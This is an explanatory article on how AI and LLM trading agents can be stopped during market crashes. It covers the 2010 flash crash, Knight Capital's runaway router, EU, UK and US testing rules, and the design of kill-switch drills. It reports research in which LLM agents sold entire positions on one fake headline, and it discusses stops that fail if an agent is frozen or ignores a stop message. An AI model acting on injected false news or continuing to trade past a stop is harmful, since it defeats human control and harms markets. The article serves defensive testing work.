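# Simulated Market Crashes and Override Tests for AI Trading Systems

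## AI trading systems, sudden crashes and the ways to stop trading

An AI trading system is software that uses machine learning or a language model to make trading decisions and can send orders to a market with little or no human approval. An override is a command from a person or a fixed rule that limits or stops the system's trading, whatever the system itself decides. Override tests check, before a real crisis, whether such a command works when prices are falling fast. Testers can rehearse the stop in a drill, run the system in a simulated crash alongside other AI traders, or feed it false information and break parts of its controls. The law already requires firms and exchanges to run some of these tests on trading algorithms in general, and researchers have tried others on AI systems, but no authority is known to run all of them.

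### From a headline to a trade

Suppose an AI trading system holds 500 shares in a chip maker. A data feed gives the model prices, news and the state of the account, and the model decides to sell everything. An automatic check called a pre-trade control compares the order with fixed limits, such as limits on size, and can block it before it reaches the market. The broker makes its own checks and forwards the order to an exchange, where a matching program searches the order book, the list of unfilled orders, for a buyer. If nobody will pay the asking price, the order stays in the book, even if someone switches off the model that produced it.

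A large trading firm may itself run every stage up to the exchange, but retail arrangements are looser. Since late May 2026, customers of the US brokerage Robinhood have been able to connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The Information reported that these agents can trade a set amount of money without a human approving each transaction. The agent may run on the customer's laptop, in which case the broker can refuse its orders but cannot shut down the model.

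Computers have traded by fixed rules for decades. A program that sells whenever the price drops 2% below its hourly average gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can work out from the code when it will sell. An LLM trading agent instead uses a large language model to make decisions based on prices, news and its own position, and these differences affect how people can stop it.

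It interprets text, so a sentence can move it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position to manage and showed them one fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did the same on the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. (Human traders fell for that one too, of course.)

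An LLM trading agent may respond to the same news by selling one day and doing nothing the next, because language models usually produce each word partly by chance and a supplier can update the model behind the product. The agent can also be slow. Many published designs pass a decision along a chain of analyst, researcher, manager and trader roles, each a separate use of a language model, and the whole chain may take minutes. Other AI trading systems, such as a small neural network that reads only prices, can act in a fraction of a second. If the emergency stop for an LLM trading agent is a message asking the model to stop, it is subject to the same delays and variation as the agent's other decisions.

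### How a flash crash feeds on itself

A flash crash is a steep price drop that happens within minutes and largely reverses soon after. The standard example is the crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their joint account of it that September as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

The May 6 flash crash began when a large investor, seeking to protect shares it already owned against a fall, set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures*. The program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo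 Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

That rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed contracts among themselves and the count rose to 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought the first contracts from a large sell order in E-Mini stock index futures and soon wanted to sell them. The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44 p.m. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to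 $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. The regulators concluded that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to trade easily without moving the price.

Individual stocks suffered a second crisis. Many automated traders had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far too quickly. The pauses worked, but with those firms gone there were hardly any orders left to trade against, and some shares traded at a penny. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes a part of the regulators' report devoted to this withdrawal of key participants and the "evaporation of liquidity" that followed.

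At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost nearly 1,000 points and regained much of that within minutes. By then the original seller had sold about $1.9 billion of its contracts, less than half of the order.

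Critics have questioned the regulators' explanation, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive E-Mini orders that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed is still disputed, but the loop of selling, churning and withdrawal doesn't depend on who started it.

AI trading systems could also set off the same loop through herding, in which many traders take the same side at the same time because they imitate each other or respond alike to the same signal. Agents built on the same few models and fed the same news are obvious candidates for this. In *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, former quantitative trader Irene Aldridge says that agents searching the same public data may crowd into similar positions. The article cites a precedent from 2007,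 when a number of computer-driven funds rushed to sell at once.

### Where trading can be stopped

Six kinds of stop lie between the model and the market as a whole. The table starts with the one nearest the model.

| Stop | Who triggers it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Rule within the system | The firm's or customer's own software, at a preset limit | Shares and contracts already held; orders already in the book, unless the rule cancels them too |
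| Kill functionality | The firm's staff, or an automatic monitor | Everything the firm holds; every other firm |
| Broker's block | The broker | The customer's holdings; accounts at other brokers; the model, which keeps running |
| Exchange's cancellation of a member's orders | The exchange, on its own initiative or at the member's request | The member's orders on other exchanges; its holdings |
| Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) | Automatic price bands; the stock's listing exchange declares the pause | All other stocks; the system's ability to trade them |
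| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall in the S&P 500 past a fixed threshold | Currencies, cryptocurrencies and foreign markets; all holdings |

A rule within the system can be as simple as sending no more orders once the account has lost 3% that day. Ordinary code has to enforce the rule, without waiting for the language model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents and found no paper that describes such a halt. Seven of the 15 had released code, and none of the seven enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. These were research prototypes, and none of the seven releases included the part that sends orders. A firm that used one would have to build that part and might well add limits to it, though it might not.

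Kill functionality lets a firm cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. To use it, the firm needs an accurate list of its live orders and a working connection to every venue holding them, and some orders will be filled before the cancellation arrives. It is hard to say how common kill functionality is for AI. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. That figure combines two different gaps and covers AI models generally, so it isn't the share of trading desks without a kill switch.

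For a customer whose agent runs at home, the broker is the first outside party able to intervene. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood keeps the agent's account separate from the customer's main portfolio, so the agent can use only the money deposited there. Finovate's *Robinhood Lets Agents Trade Stocks and Make Payments* (2026) also lists spending limits, manual approvals and live monitoring. These guardrails protect the customer from a large loss, but they do much less to protect the market if thousands of small accounts sell together, each within its limits.

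An exchange can cancel all of a member firm's orders and cut its connection, but only on its own market, and US stocks trade on more than a dozen exchanges as well as on private venues. If the member is a broker, its other customers may also lose their orders.

The two outermost stops respond to prices, regardless of who is trading. The US Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule bars trades outside a moving price band centred on the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. During most of the day, the band extends 5% either way for large companies' stocks above $3 and 10% for most other stocks above $3. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. If a large company's stock has averaged $100, the lower edge of its band is $95. If sellers are offering at $95 and no buyer clears those offers within 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the stock on all US exchanges for five minutes. Traders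 may still enter and cancel orders for the auction that reopens trading.

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price band moves down with a price that falls slowly, so a stock can lose a great deal of its value without a pause. A price can also touch the edge of the band and recover before the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause have passed. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a fake headline crashed the price in every run with 400 agents, yet none of their 300 headline runs triggered an LULD pause. This result comes from one simulation and may not carry over to a real exchange, but it is reason enough not to rely on LULD if a kill switch fails.

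The market-wide circuit breaker pauses all US stock trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Level 1 halts occurred on four days in March 2020. In 2010 the rule used the Dow and its lowest threshold was 10%, so it did not stop trading on 6 May, when the Dow was down about 9.2% at its lowest point. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and introduced LULD.

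### How far AI trading had gone by late 2026

Professional financial firms had been cautious in adopting AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as generative or agentic systems, in a way that would present a risk to the financial system as a whole. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By the middle of the year, according to Wang and Saxena, the Bank was warning publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

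In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, but their view fits with S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, where investment professionals described using AI mostly to find and summarise research, with people making the decisions. But in an interview covered in Al Bayan's *AI agents will soon trade bonds*, HSBC's head of corporate and institutional banking said banks might let AI agents execute trades within two years, though with humans still involved in the decisions. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* describes an existing exception, an exchange-traded fund launched in the summer of 2026 whose investment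 decisions come from the firm's own AI agent.

Retail customers moved faster. In *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*, Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts since May, up from about 70,000 in early July. Some of them may not have traded through the accounts, and the sums were small. According to the company's second-quarter results, nearly 100,000 customers held just over $100 million in these accounts in late July, or roughly $1,000 each. That total was about 0.03% of the $369 billion on the platform and a fortieth of the 2010 sell order.

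A snapshot from July may soon be out of date, though. On the day of the September announcement, Robinhood also introduced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that they would be available to millions of users, with a choice of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A very large group of customers may therefore come to rely on two suppliers. The US chief executive of Moomoo, a rival platform, estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, although this is a forecast from someone selling the product. Even so, the more immediate danger is probably many small accounts trading the same thinly traded stock, where a modest amount of selling moves the price, rather than a market-wide crash like the one in 2010.

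### Two questions for a test

Testing whether the stop works involves one firm and its equipment. Someone gives the command, and the testers measure the time to halt, from the first sign of trouble until the system's last live order is cancelled or filled. They also record the residual exposure, which is the positions and obligations the firm still holds afterwards. This second measure is needed because if the 2010 seller had stopped its program at the bottom of the crash, it would have had no orders in the market but would still have lacked about $2.2 billion of its hedge.

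Whether it helps to stop trading during a crash depends on what other traders do. On 6 May 2010, the automated systems that paused worked as intended, and each firm was arguably right to pause, but together they removed orders that other sellers needed. The five-second halt in the E-Mini stopped buyers and sellers alike, and the price recovered afterward. A firm that tests its kill switch in a quiet market can't learn how other traders would respond in a crash, because none of them react to the test. A simulated crash can show how they might react, but not whether the person authorized to use the kill switch would be available.

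## What current rules require firms and exchanges to test

In the EU and the UK, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and it must test its systems every year. The same rules apply whether the algorithm is a neural network or a simple rule-based program. US law places more of the responsibility on brokers and exchanges and gives them more freedom in how they test.

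### Which trading the European rules cover

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, quotes that definition in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains that an order still counts if a trader has to approve it before it goes out, because the computer has chosen the details. An LLM trading agent that decides to sell 500 shares at $40 is trading algorithmically even if an employee has to click "send". A model that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided no algorithm handles the execution.

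The duties fall on investment firms and some other members of exchanges. A retail customer who runs an agent on a laptop doesn't have to test anything.

### RTS 6, the standard for trading firms

The details are in a regulatory technical standard called RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes the UK version in its handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

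Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it using methods that ensure it does nothing unintended, keeps working in a stressed market without adding to disorder, and can be switched off in those conditions if necessary. The firm runs these tests on systems separate from its live ones. Before launch, it also limits the algorithm's orders and positions, the number of instruments it can trade, and the number of venues it can trade on.

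After launch, Article 9 requires the firm to assess itself every year, but nobody from outside the firm has to take part. The firm reviews its algorithms, approval procedures, continuity plans and compliance with the law, and its risk managers write up the results in a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, audit the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

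As part of this yearly exercise, Article 10 requires the firm to run stress tests to check that its trading systems and controls "can withstand increased order flows or market stresses". The firm designs the tests itself, but they must include one run at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and another at twice its highest trading volume over the same period.

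Suppose a firm's busiest day in those six months had 40 million messages and 600,000 trades. If the firm counts by the day, it has to run one test with 80 million messages and another with 1.2 million trades. But Article 10 doesn't specify the period over which to count, and the choice affects how demanding the test is. Spread evenly over the eight and a half hours of a London trading day, 80 million messages come to about 2,600 a second. If the firm's busiest second had 9,000 messages, the test would run at less than a third of a load the firm has already handled. A careful tester would also double the busiest second and test at 18,000 messages a second.

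The six-month window has a similar weakness. If the same firm handled 100 million messages in one day during a crash seven months ago, that day no longer counts, and the 80 million in the test are fewer than the firm has already handled.

In its briefing, ESMA considers the message test relatively straightforward but the trade test harder, because a trade must go through the full cycle from order creation to processing after execution. For the trade test, it therefore expects evidence that gives "a reasonable level of assurance".

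Article 12 requires firms to have kill functionality that works "immediately" and on every venue they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets staff stop one algorithm while the others keep running.

Article 10 of RTS 6 includes kill functionality among the controls that must withstand stress, so a firm that ran the doubled volumes without cancelling any orders would struggle to show that it had complied. But neither of the two compulsory runs is a test of the kill switch itself. RTS 6 also doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, so two firms could each report a successful test even if one took half a second to clear its orders and the other took a minute.

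Article 14 requires a firm to have a policy on when to use its kill functionality, a way to shut down an algorithm, and an alternative way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must test these continuity arrangements every year, and its plans must allow for the loss of staff, suppliers, data centres and critical data. Article 16 requires it to test its contact procedures periodically, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. Article 15 requires a limit on repeated executions of the same strategy. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

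The UK text has barely changed. The version of Article 9 dated 23 October 2025 refers to UK law where the earlier one cited the EU directive, but the stress test is word for word the same. The earlier version is on the UK's legislation website under *Resilience of Trading Systems*. In March 2026, the FCA's *Quarterly consultation paper No. 51* (2026) proposed moving some provisions of RTS 1, a different standard that covers market transparency. ESMA's February briefing is not binding and does not change the EU rules.

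### RTS 7, the standard for exchanges

Exchanges and other trading venues have a separate standard, RTS 7. Article 14 (*Periodic review of the performance and capacity of the algorithmic trading systems* in the FCA's handbook) requires them to simulate adverse scenarios and identify which cause failures, outages or errors in matching buyers with sellers.

Trading venues face a tougher message test than trading firms. The test starts at the highest number of messages the venue has handled in the past five years, while a firm's looks back only six months, so a crash stays in the venue's calculation for much longer. The venue must also simulate unexpected behaviour in its own operations, and random combinations of that behaviour with stressed and normal markets. The tests must cover every phase of trading and every type of instrument. Either an independent assessor or a department other than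 the one under review must carry out the evaluation, and the venue must keep a record of the review and any repairs for at least five years.

Article 14 also requires the venue to simulate its members' activities over their existing connections to verify hardware, software and communications. This differs from simulating a crash, because a venue could reproduce the traffic of 200 members without letting any of them react to a falling price.

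### The US rules

The US counterpart to RTS 6, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), is narrower. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or give customers that access. Their pre-trade controls must, among other things, block orders in securities that the firm or its customer may not trade. According to SEC staff guidance, these checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. If a customer's AI agent trades through such a broker, neither the customer nor the agent should be able to loosen the checks.

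Under the SEC rule adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), a broker must review its market-access business at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification in its guidance *Market Access Rule*. The SEC rule does not require tests at doubled volumes, as Europe does, and brokers choose their own tests.

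*Regulation SCI* (Systems Compliance and Integrity, 2014) covers exchanges, clearing agencies, larger private trading venues and the processors that combine market data. It doesn't cover trading firms, except when an exchange selects them to join a test. Each covered organisation must run "periodic capacity stress tests", though the regulation doesn't prescribe a volume, and must have objective, experienced people review its systems every calendar year. It must also test its network and firewalls against intruders at least once every three years. The regulation classes the systems that carry out trading halts as critical, and organisations must plan to restore them within two hours of a wide-scale disruption.

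Exchanges must also test their backup plans with selected members at least every 12 months. According to the *Reg SCI PlayBook* (2025) from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body, the 2025 test did not measure capacity, and members could not pass or fail. Some exchanges publish results, while others give members a scorecard of capabilities and problems. *Reg SCI vs Industry Test 2026*, also from SIFMA, describes the 2026 version as each organisation's test of its own backup systems, rather than an end-to-end test of the industry. As of August 2026, the government's online edition of federal regulations still contained the testing requirement, under *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*.

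The New York Stock Exchange's market-wide circuit-breaker rule requires the exchange to join every industry-wide test of the circuit breaker and designated member firms to join at least one a year. The SEC made the rule permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The exchange's original proposal did not require the exchange itself to take part in the tests, but the exchange added that duty after the SEC questioned the omission.

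Each firm has to attest that it is able to do four things, or has attempted them:

- receive and process the message that halts trading
- receive and process the message that restarts it
- receive and process market data about the halt
- send orders after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt in the way it usually trades

"Attempted" is a low bar, because a firm whose system failed to read the halt message can still complete the attestation. The firm must, however, tell the exchange which message it could not process and, if known, why. The SEC describes the exercise as a test of "certain basic messaging functionalities". Exchanges can hold it when there is no live trading to disrupt. The exchange MIAX Pearl Equities, for example, scheduled one for a weekend in *2025 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, September 13, 2025* (2025). It announced the next round in January with *Market Wide Circuit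 Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026), and participation was again mandatory for certain members.

During the four market-wide halts of March 2020, all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading in time. But some options kept trading, and exchanges had to void about 5,000 options trades reported after the halts had begun. Nasdaq's options markets then changed their systems to remove the delay in stopping trading. The SEC concluded that the circuit breakers had operated as designed, but it found the evidence "not conclusive" on whether they had calmed the market. A yearly message test can't show whether halts calm the market, because it doesn't involve frightened sellers.

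### What supervisors found at trading firms

The FCA checked how firms apply RTS 6 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to follow up on particular areas. This method is better at finding a missing policy or a weak argument than at finding a kill switch that doesn't work, and the FCA doesn't report testing any kill switches itself.

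Most of the ten firms the FCA reviewed understood their obligations, and all had adequate pre-trade controls. Their tests in simulated markets varied much more. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed real periods of market stress, and others did both. The FCA praised firms that chose turbulent periods and that quickly added each new market shock to their test data. Some firms also ran simulations routinely, without waiting for a new algorithm or a major change. Firms usually introduced algorithms to live trading slowly, and the FCA liked it when they sent small pilot trades first and watched them closely.

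At the weaker firms, simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. Some firms tested without a formal written policy. A few self-assessments omitted whole parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing.

The finding most relevant to AI is that firms using algorithms bought from outside vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests and sometimes lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. A firm that rents a language model from a large AI company is likely to have a worse version of this problem, because the supplier didn't build the model for trading.

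Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA didn't present them as representative. Its published findings include no results for kill functionality, so they don't show how fast any of the ten could stop trading.

ESMA wrote its briefing partly in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but how they set and managed them varied widely and was "not always robust". ESMA warns against checking only the small orders that an algorithm splits a large order into. If the limit is 10,000 shares per order and a faulty program sends 100 orders of 5,000, every order passes the check and 500,000 shares go to market. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, the smaller orders and their running total.

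### What ESMA says about AI

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and it asks firms and national regulators to apply the existing articles to it. Regulators should check how a firm takes AI into account in its yearly self-assessment. Compliance staff must already understand in general terms how the firm's algorithms work. From this, ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. That standard is demanding for a large language model, and ESMA's briefing doesn't specify what kind of explanation would be enough.

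A firm must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA says it would be good practice to consider a new test after changes such as retraining or modifying a machine-learning component, replacing an outside provider or data feed, or altering the logic of the kill switch. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. Firms should consider the full range of these signals when they set the limits in their pre-trade controls. They also have to test the controls before use, after a major change to the algorithm behind them, and after any incident or market shift that suggests the controls may no longer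 work.

A firm that outsources its algorithms should be able to suspend them unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. For an AI trading system, this suggests placing a stop at the firm's own order gateway, because a stop that relies on the supplier's servers may not work during a supplier outage.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. According to ESMA, the Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Transparency duties may apply if a system interacts directly with people. ESMA may update the briefing as technology develops (ESMA, 2026).

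### Whether these rules are enough for AI

Technology-neutral rules make good sense for controls that cancel or block orders. A command that cancels every order works the same way whether the orders came from a language model or a spreadsheet, and a price limit applies regardless of why an algorithm entered an order to sell at a penny. Separate rules for AI would also need a definition of AI, and firms would have a reason to design around it. By the time regulators agreed on tests for one kind of model, traders might well be using another.

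The existing wording also covers more than the two volume runs. RTS 6 requires an algorithm to work in stressed markets and to have an off switch, and Article 10 refers to "market stresses" as well as order flows. A supervisor could argue that the law already calls for something like a simulated crash test of an LLM trading agent. The weakness is mostly in the specific tests the rules set out, and a firm that runs only those tests will learn little about how its AI behaves.

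Doubling the message volume checks whether computers can keep up. An LLM trading agent may send very few orders. If it sent 150 on its busiest day, a laptop could easily handle a test with 300. The test might be useful if it included calls to the model's supplier, which may respond slowly or refuse requests when demand rises, but it still wouldn't show whether the agent's decisions were sensible.

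Message volume also doesn't reveal correlated decisions. Imagine 40 firms that each hold 50,000 shares in the same company and use agents built on the same model. A false headline appears, and each agent sends one order to sell all its firm's shares, which is within the firm's size limit. The exchange receives only 40 messages, but they offer 2 million shares to buyers who want perhaps 300,000. The price collapses while the computers are almost idle, and all 40 firms could have passed their stress tests the week before.

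The duty to retest after a material change does cover changes in a model's behaviour. If a firm tests its agent in January and the supplier updates the model in March, the firm should consider testing again. RTS 6 also requires records of when each material change to trading software was made, who made it and who approved it. A firm that rents its model can know when to retest and keep these records only if the supplier announces its changes. The retest must also cover what the agent decides, because running the January volumes again would probably give the same result.

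The hardest gap for a single firm to close is testing the effects of many firms acting at once. MiFID II deliberately regulates both trading firms and the venues they use. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but each side then tests mainly its own systems. Neither the European volume tests nor the US circuit-breaker test requires several firms' algorithms to trade in the same simulated market, where one firm's selling would change what the others see.

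Article 14 of RTS 6 requires that a firm can shut down its algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", but a firm can promise this only to a limited extent. It can estimate the effect of its own exit from a normal market, but the harm on 6 May 2010 came from many firms exiting at once. To test for that, it would need to know when its competitors' systems would also stop, and it has no right to see their plans.

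## How to test that the stop works

Neither of the volume runs in RTS 6 tests the kill switch, so a firm has to design its own drill to find out whether its stop works. The most useful official guidance comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. In a supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) asks for both manual and automatic kill switches. It also asks firms to check periodically that the switches work and how quickly they act, and to specify what happens to orders already in the market.

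No authority is known to publish a standard drill, but a firm can get most of what it needs to build one from these expectations, two trading accidents and one exchange's test. The testers first list every route the system can use to send orders, set the pass criteria and choose where to run the drill. They then trigger the stop without warning the operators, measure what happens, compare the firm's records with the exchange's, and restart the system in a controlled way.

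### List every route to the market

A stop covers only the routes its designers knew about. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks, lost control of a route it had forgotten. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split each customer order into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on. The function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter it relied on in 2005 and did not retest the function.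 When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders even after the customer's order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

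Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but the firm had no procedure for halting the router, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the whole router would have interrupted service to customers, but staff could have done it without understanding the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

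The list of routes should therefore let someone cut off trading without first working out what went wrong. For each route, it should give the server, the software version, the account, the exchange connection and the people who can shut the route. Firms may already have some of this information. The PRA expects an inventory of algorithms, another of risk controls (including limits the firm has set at an exchange), and a document showing how the systems fit together. In its review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that most had complete inventories of their algorithms, although some didn't name the people approved to operate them.

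An inventory for an LLM trading agent should cover the tools the agent can trade through as well as the algorithms. Besides its main broker connection, the agent may have a login at a backup broker, a web browser that can open an order page, or another agent that accepts its instructions. The inventory should also include orders that have left the agent but not yet reached an exchange, such as a large order that separate execution software is releasing in pieces over the day.

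Testers can check the list of routes by matching it against every order in a week of trade records from the exchanges and brokers. An order that matches no route reveals one missing from the list. This method can't find routes that nobody has used lately, such as Knight's old function, which had been idle for nine years. So testers also have to compare the software on every server and remove or disable whatever shouldn't be there.

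### Fix the pass criteria before the drill

A firm that sets its pass marks after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. The rules don't set any pass marks, so the table gives examples for six criteria, based on a system that sends $400,000 of orders a second.

| Criterion | What the testers record | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Seconds from the first sign of trouble until no order is live | 2 seconds with an automatic trigger; 20 with a manual one |
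| Orders still live | Orders open at any exchange once the firm's own screen shows none | None |
| Orders sent after the stop | Orders that leave the firm after the stop command takes effect | None |
| Residual exposure | Positions and obligations that remain, compared with those at the start | An increase of at most $0.8 million with an automatic trigger; $8 million with a manual one |
| False halts | Stops that fire during normal trading | At most one a month |
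| Stop while the model is busy or unresponsive | The results above with the model idle, in mid-decision and frozen | The same pass marks in every state |

The time to halt depends heavily on when the clock starts. At Knight, an internal system began sending e-mails about the disabled function at 8:01 a.m., and staff had received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If the faulty trading ran for 45 minutes from the open, Knight's time to halt was about two and a quarter hours from the first e-mail. A firm that starts the clock when someone presses the stop button might report a few seconds for the same incident.

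The count of orders sent after the stop also depends on the clocks. If the firm's clock and the exchange's differ by half a second, the count will be off by 25 for a system sending 50 orders a second. Testers should synchronise the clocks beforehand and record the remaining error.

The last row of the table matters most for an LLM trading agent. Suppose the stop arrives while the agent is waiting for a response from its supplier's model, and forty seconds later the response comes back as an order to sell 500 shares. If the stop closed the firm's gateway, the last server an order passes through, the order can't go out, but if the stop was only a message to the agent, it may. Testers should also freeze the agent completely, because a stop that needs the agent's acknowledgement will then never complete. The FCA found that many firms already run their pre-trade checks at an internal gateway,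 where they could also put a stop that doesn't depend on the agent.

### What each second costs

Suppose a system sends 50 orders a second, each for 200 shares at $40. Each order is worth $8,000, so the system sends $400,000 of orders every second. The total is

value sent = orders per second × shares per order × price × seconds until the stop takes effect

The FCA's text of RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. If the alert takes the full five seconds, the operator takes 25 seconds to read it and decide, and cancellation takes six seconds, the costs are as follows.

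| Stage | Seconds | Orders sent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 250 | $2.0 million |
| Decision | 25 | 1,250 | $10.0 million |
| Cancellation | 6 | 300 | $2.4 million |
| Total | 36 | 1,800 | $14.4 million |

If an automatic stop does all this in two seconds, the system sends 100 orders worth $0.8 million before it stops. Halving the decision time would prevent $5 million of orders, while halving the cancellation time would prevent only $1.2 million. If the operator also needs a 90-second call to get a manager's permission, the system sends another $36 million of orders.

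These figures measure orders sent, not money lost. If every order is a sale, all of them fill, and the price then rises by 2%, the firm is about $288,000 worse off than if it had kept the shares. The formula also assumes the price stays at $40, which is least realistic in a falling market, where the orders themselves push the price. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

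A stop also becomes less reliable as the number of connections grows. Suppose the system trades on 12 exchanges, and each connection cancels correctly 99% of the time. If the connections fail independently, the probability that all 12 work is 0.99^12, or about 89%, so roughly one stop in nine would leave orders live on at least one exchange. For all 12 to work 99% of the time, each would have to work about 99.92% of the time, and a single drill can't establish that rate.

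A firm's connections often aren't independent. If all 12 run through one gateway and fail only when it fails, the whole stop works 99% of the time, but each failure leaves orders live on all 12 exchanges at once. Testers should record the result for each connection and look for equipment that several connections share.

### Choose where to run it

An isolated copy of the trading system is the safest place to start, because testers can freeze the model or break a connection without affecting the market. The firm can build its own or use one from an exchange, a software vendor or the broker that gives it market access, but under the FCA's text of RTS 6 the firm remains fully responsible for the testing.

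The stop can work better in a copy of the trading system than in the live one. The copy may have one exchange connection instead of 12, or a simulated exchange that accepts every cancellation immediately. It may also give the operator permissions that the live system doesn't. The PRA expects testers to document any material difference between the test environment and the live one. It also expects the tests to be run by a competent team that didn't write the code, which makes awkward differences more likely to be documented.

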